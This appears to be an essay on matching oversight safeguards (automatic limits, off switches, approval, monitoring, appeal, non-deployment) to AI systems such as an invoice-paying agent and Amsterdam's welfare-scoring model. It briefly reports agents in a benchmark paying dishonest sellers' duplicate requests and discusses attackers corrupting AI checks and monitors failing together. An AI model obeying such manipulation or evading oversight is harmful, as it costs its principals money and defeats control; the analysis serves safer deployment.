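| How fast does harm occur compared with human reaction? | Faster: an automatic stop or limit | Slower: a person can approve, interrupt or override |
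| Can somebody undo the action? | No: approval beforehand, or no permission to act | Yes: an undo button or a short delay |
| Can the harmful function be separated from the rest? | Yes: a feature-level control | No: an off switch for the whole system |
| Is there a safe state? | Yes: a stop can take effect at once | No: design one before launch, or don't launch |
| Can people see the effect in one use? | Yes: overrides and complaints | Only over time: assessment before release and monitoring after it |
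| Who bears the cost of a false alarm? | Mostly the holder, who may hesitate: fix the trigger in advance | Mostly other people, so the holder may stop too readily: use a narrower measure |

Speed matters most when the harm also spreads. The loss before a stop is roughly the rate of loss multiplied by the time people take to notice, decide and halt the system. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so five minutes of discussion would have cost about $50 million. A system that can cause fast, severe and spreading harm therefore needs an automatic stop, or at least a way to stop the whole system, because nobody has time to look for the faulty part.

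If one function causes the harm and the rest of the system can run without it, a feature control disables less of the system than an off switch would. Approval suits actions that are both irreversible and rare, since a person who sees three requests a week has time to read them. When harm is slow or cumulative, no single action looks wrong, so nobody would know when to intervene. The deployer therefore has to estimate such harm before release and measure it afterwards.

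### Control before and during operation

McDermid's article for the University of York divides human control by when it happens. During operation, people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. If they don't, they have to control it beforehand by deciding whether it may run. The less direct their control, the stronger the evidence they need beforehand that the system will stop safely.

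The seven questions follow McDermid on speed and safe states. Unlike the article, they also cover whether the people at risk can reach the control and whether harm builds up too slowly for an operator to see. But McDermid is rightly stricter about the knowledge a person needs to oversee a system. A judge can check a recommended sentence against case law, but a clerk who sees only an agent's summary of an invoice has nothing to check it against, so her approval adds very little.

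*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches the form of oversight to the level of risk. That is a reasonable start, but systems with the same level of risk can need different safeguards. An invoice agent and a benefits tool might both be high-risk, but the agent may need a limit that works within seconds, while the tool may need a monthly count of errors.

The scheme in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is closer to the seven questions. It covers AI that writes, defends and attacks software, and it sets the highest level of autonomy allowed for each action using five criteria: how severe the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how long people have to decide compared with how long a review takes, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important.

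Attackers matter mainly because they change the answers to the seven questions, none of which mentions them. A fraudster who learns how to fool an invoice agent can turn a rare mistake into a common one, so a deployer that expects attacks should answer the questions pessimistically.

### Why most systems need a combination

The answers for one system rarely all lead to the same safeguard. The clinic's assistant can damage the diary in a minute, which calls for an automatic limit, and it can also misjudge one group of patients for a year, which calls for monitoring. The clinic needs both safeguards because neither would catch the other problem.

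*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a hiring example in which different people hold different controls. An AI system transcribes interviews and evaluates the applicants, and the main risk is that it transcribes some applicants badly and so evaluates them unfairly. The person assessing an applicant can ignore the evaluation. People who oversee the whole system can turn off the evaluation module, and compliance staff can both turn it off and propose a fix. An assessor who sees one garbled transcript can help that applicant at once but may not realise that the same thing happens to everyone with a certain accent.

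*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that people who monitor only a system's overall performance can cover many decisions but notice harm to individuals late. An appeal lets an affected person challenge a decision without waiting for reviewers to notice the harm.

For irreversible actions, reviewing records afterwards may not be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses agents that send emails, make payments or change live databases. It argues that if an irreversible result would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, deployers need confirmation prompts, undo functions where possible, and limits they can adjust. It also suggests letting an agent continue with steps that don't depend on the pending approval. Approvals then cause less delay, because one doubtful payment doesn't hold up unrelated steps.

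When something goes wrong, a deployer with several safeguards can follow Feldgoise and colleagues' rule of using the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. If an invoice agent keeps paying one supplier twice, the company can block payments to that supplier. If the agent is double-paying many suppliers, the company can remove its ability to make payments but let it keep reading invoices. If nobody knows what the agent is doing, the company should stop it completely and narrow the restriction later.

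Layers help less if they fail on the same cases. Ghanem writes the probability that a flaw gets past a checker as

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a given situation, t is the chance that the checker misses it, and the last term measures how far the two rise and fall together. The same sum works for two checks in a row. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad payments. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1 percent would get past both. But suppose that each misses 2 percent of the easy half and 18 percent of the hard half. Each still misses 10 percent on average, yet 1.64 percent now gets past both.

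Two AI models trained on similar data may fail on many of the same cases, while a program that looks up whether the company has already paid an invoice will probably fail on different ones. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this effect across AI systems that build, defend and test the same software, though studies of pairs of systems suggest that it exists.

### Three systems, the same questions

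The three systems below are invented. The first translates web pages inside a browser, the second reads and pays a company's invoices, and the third ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors, so officers can investigate the highest-ranked ones.

| Question | Browser translation | Invoice agent | Ranking of benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be harmed, and can they reach the control? | The reader, who can | The company, which can, and its suppliers, who can't | Claimants, who can't |
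| How fast? | As fast as she reads | Hundreds of payments an hour | Days for one claimant, months for a pattern |
| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, until she acts on it | Only if the recipient returns the money | Partly: late money doesn't undo an eviction |
| Can the function be separated? | Yes | Yes: it can read invoices without paying them | Yes: officers can choose claims another way |
| Is there a safe state? | The original page | Unpaid invoices in a queue, for a few days | The old process, if enough officers remain |
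| Can people see the effect in one use? | Only if they know the language | Usually, when somebody checks the accounts | No |
| Who bears the cost of a false alarm? | The reader, who loses a translation | The company, and suppliers who wait for money | Claimants, if the old process is slower or less fair |
| First answer | Feature control | Payment limit, with an off switch behind it | Assessment, monitoring and appeal |

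#### Translation in a browser

Most of the answers suggest a setting like Firefox's. The reader controls it, the rest of the browser works with the feature off, and she can return to the original page with a click. Asking her permission before every page would only annoy her.

It is doubtful whether she can spot a mistake, and a published study on this question would change the recommendation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. The visitors read four of her messages in Spanish and English and, after each one, chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. Two of the four translations contained errors.

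When a translation was misleading, visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often. Fluent Spanish speakers performed about as well as they did with correct translations. Visitors with no Spanish couldn't notice awkward English that other English speakers had noticed in earlier checks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the original language rely on bad translations because they have no way to judge them, rather than because they feel confident.

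The task was a game with nothing at stake, and only 36 of the visitors were highly proficient in Spanish. But the result makes sense, and it means an off switch works best for the people who least need the translation. The browser should keep the switch and add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reader's judgement. For example, it could separately check pages about medicines, contracts or payments, and advise her not to act on a doubtful passage until someone who knows the language has read it. One way to check is to answer the same questions from the original and from the translation, then compare the answers. Xiao and colleagues report that such feedback has helped people decide whether a translation is safe to share, but it is unclear whether it also helps them understand the content correctly.

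#### An agent that pays invoices

For the invoice agent, the company can estimate what each safeguard would save. These are the assumptions:

- **Invoices.** The company receives 1,000 a month. Of these, 960 average $500, and 40 are above $5,000 and average $20,000.
- **Ordinary errors.** The agent pays one invoice in 200 wrongly, whatever its size, and the company never recovers the money.
- **Runaway fault.** In any month there is a 1 percent chance that the agent starts repeating small payments at $100,000 an hour. Without an off switch, staff need eight hours to get the bank to freeze the account.
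- **Whole-system stop.** An alarm and an off switch cut the eight hours to half an hour. There is one false alarm every two months, which costs $1,000.
- **Payment limit.** The payment software refuses any single payment above $5,000 and any daily total above $40,000. Staff pay the 40 large invoices by hand, which costs $15 each, and get one in 1,000 wrong. Honest payments that hit the daily limit cost $100 a month in delays. Staff notice a runaway fault before the next day's payments begin.
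- **Approval of large payments.** A reviewer spends $4 worth of time on each invoice above $5,000 and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones.

The table shows the expected loss per month in dollars.

| Safeguard | Small errors | Large errors | Runaway fault | Running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 14,400 |
| Whole-system stop | 2,400 | 4,000 | 500 | 500 | 7,400 |
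| Payment limit | 2,400 | 800 | 400 | 700 | 4,300 |
| Approval of large payments | 2,400 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 160 | 12,160 |

The limit is the best choice because it reduces losses from both ordinary errors and the runaway fault. The stop does not reduce losses from ordinary errors, and approval does not catch the runaway fault because nobody reviews the small payments that make it up.

Different assumptions could change this order. If a runaway fault happened less than about once in 23 years, instead of about once in eight, approval would rank above the stop. If the reviewer missed 86 percent of wrong payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, approval would save only $400 a month compared with no safeguard. The limit's advantage depends on staff being more accurate than the agent. If staff also paid one large invoice in 200 wrongly, the limit would cost $7,500 a month, slightly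 more than the stop.

The agent's error rate is mostly a guess, but there is some evidence. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models 80 small purchasing tasks each, using real payments but simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. About 12 percent of the 960 runs contained a payment or budget error. Three of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, made none. Even models from the same company differed greatly. When sellers asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

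About a third of the tasks were designed to trap the agent, so ordinary invoices should produce fewer errors. But 80 tasks are too few to rule out an error rate of a few percent, even for the models that made no errors. The researchers also work for the company whose service they used to access the models. A business would do better to test its agent on copies of its own invoices, with a few planted duplicates.

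Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. Duplicate payments and payments above the listed price were the main cause of 63 percent of the failed runs, and ordinary software can detect both. If these checks stopped the same share of the small errors here, the cost of those errors would fall from $2,400 a month to about $890. The checks would also delay some legitimate invoices, such as rent invoices for the same amount in consecutive months.

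The answer would change if a researcher spent a morning with the accounts clerk and saw her pay the large invoices by copying the amount and bank details from the agent's summary. She would be repeating any mistakes in the summary, so the limit would lose most of its advantage on large payments. The company could hide the summary until she has entered the details from the original invoice. If it can't make her check independent of the agent, it should expect little benefit from having her pay by hand.

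The table counts only the company's losses. A false alarm might cost the company $1,000, but a plumber waiting for $3,000 may be unable to pay her own staff. She has no control over the agent, so the company should at least tell suppliers when payments stop and give them a number to call.

#### A tool that ranks benefit claims

A claimant can't turn off the ranking and may not know it exists. She also can't tell from her own case whether it treats people like her unfairly. These constraints favor assessing the ranking before release, monitoring it against a set limit afterwards, and letting claimants appeal to somebody who can change the outcome.

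Amsterdam used most of these safeguards. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications on 15 characteristics to decide which to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. It consulted experts, tested for bias and asked a council of benefit recipients and their advocates for comments.

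In 2022 tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city adjusted the training data, which seemed to solve the problem, and began a live pilot in 2023. An enforcement employee checked the model's labels, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

The bias then reappeared in the opposite direction. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, found that women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals fared worse than other applicants. The city also investigated more people instead of fewer. One likely reason is that more than half of the past cases used to train the model had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it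 might not have removed the bias.

The monitoring worked in that it revealed the problem and the city acted. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot after it had processed nearly 1,600 applications. People on the project had wanted about another year to improve the model. It probably helped that the decision belonged to a politician who would have to defend the results in public.

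The city still had to choose which kind of unfairness to measure. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 percent of the Dutch and 33.3 percent of the non-Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but claimants should have a say in it because it affects who gets hurt.

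Claimants' preferences could change which safeguard suits an AI system that decides welfare claims. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about imaginary AI systems that decided claims faster than officials but usually made more wrongful refusals. In the first two of their three studies, claimants were about 6 points less willing than other people, on a 100-point scale, to let the AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. In the third study, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

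In the British study, Dong and colleagues told some participants that people could appeal against a wrongful refusal, but this made no significant difference to their preferences. Claimants still need a right of appeal, but an agency can't assume that offering one will persuade them to consent. The differences in willingness are small, and the systems were hypothetical. But if an agency wants a ranking tool mainly to save time, and its own claimants say they would rather wait for an officer, it has little reason left to use the tool.

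### Choosing the cheapest safeguard

An organisation that answers the seven questions itself can choose answers that lead to the safeguard it already wanted. In the invoice example, approval is the cheapest safeguard to run, at $160 a month, but the worst of the three overall. A finance director who compared only running costs would choose it, and could truthfully tell the board that a human reviews every large payment.

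Forms alone don't prevent this. In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) compiled 245 questions for assessing AI risks, including one about a stop button. They warn that yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking, and say that answers need evidence. For the seven questions, a claim that staff can react in time should be backed by a timed drill, and a claim that somebody can undo an action by a record of them doing it.

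Writing down the answers before anyone prices the options would also help, as would having someone outside the project answer the first and last questions. This works best when the organisation bears the losses itself, because a better calculation may then change its decision. It works less well for a benefits agency, where wrongful investigations harm claimants far more than the agency. In that case, the law has to require the stronger safeguard or give claimants some power over the choice.

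### Keeping an off switch anyway

A different criticism is that every system needs a whole-system stop, regardless of the answers. Ghanem makes a good argument that people need a way to halt a process from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted the AI models it relies on may also have corrupted every check that uses those models. Ghanem keeps this power at every level of autonomy.

In the invoice example, the alarm and off switch add nothing as long as the payment limit works, because a runaway fault hits the daily limit before staff can react. But if the limit failed in one out of ten runaway faults, they would save another $750 a month on average, which is more than their false alarms cost. They break even if the limit fails about one time in 15. A manual switch with no automatic alarm would be slower, but it would avoid the software's false alarms.

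Any system that can act should have an off switch, and the answers to the seven questions should determine what comes before it. For a browser's translation feature, closing the browser is enough. A system that causes harm when it stops, such as a fleet of driverless cars, needs a safe state first, because without one the off switch may be its most dangerous control.

### Choosing not to deploy

In March 2022, Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city to discontinue the Smart Check experiment rather than add a safeguard. The council wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city had already dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's comments, but it went ahead with the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told reporters that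 the city had used every recommended tool on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

People choosing safeguards for a system that somebody already plans to use can easily overlook the option of not building it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of incidents. Organisations had dropped 85 percent of them only after deployment, though that figure partly reflects the database, because unlaunched systems rarely make the news. In a small survey of practitioners, most reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. Chappidi and Singh also note that very few tools for responsible AI treat abandonment as an acceptable outcome.

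The seven questions can rule out some systems. If harm is severe and irreversible, happens faster than people can react, and no automatic limit or safe state can contain it, the deployer has no suitable safeguard to choose. The same is true if harm appears only over time and nobody will pay to measure it. In McDermid's terms, people then exercise control by refusing to let the system operate.

Other systems might pass all seven and still be wrong to use. De Zwart doubts that a city should judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, and a better off switch wouldn't address that objection. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it difficult to say whether governments should use algorithms for fraud detection if they can't rule out discrimination. The people a system would be used to assess should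 help settle these political questions before a city spends half a million euros on it, as Amsterdam did.

Refusing a system also leaves the old process in place, including any bias in it. Amsterdam's own analysis found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the pilot meant going back to that bias. This is a good reason to fix the caseworkers' process, but a weak one to deploy a model that showed similar bias and flagged more people. The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' process but has repeatedly postponed it.

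De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. It could use many of the same techniques, but most of the seven answers would change. Someone the software wrongly picked out would get a letter they could ignore instead of an investigation.
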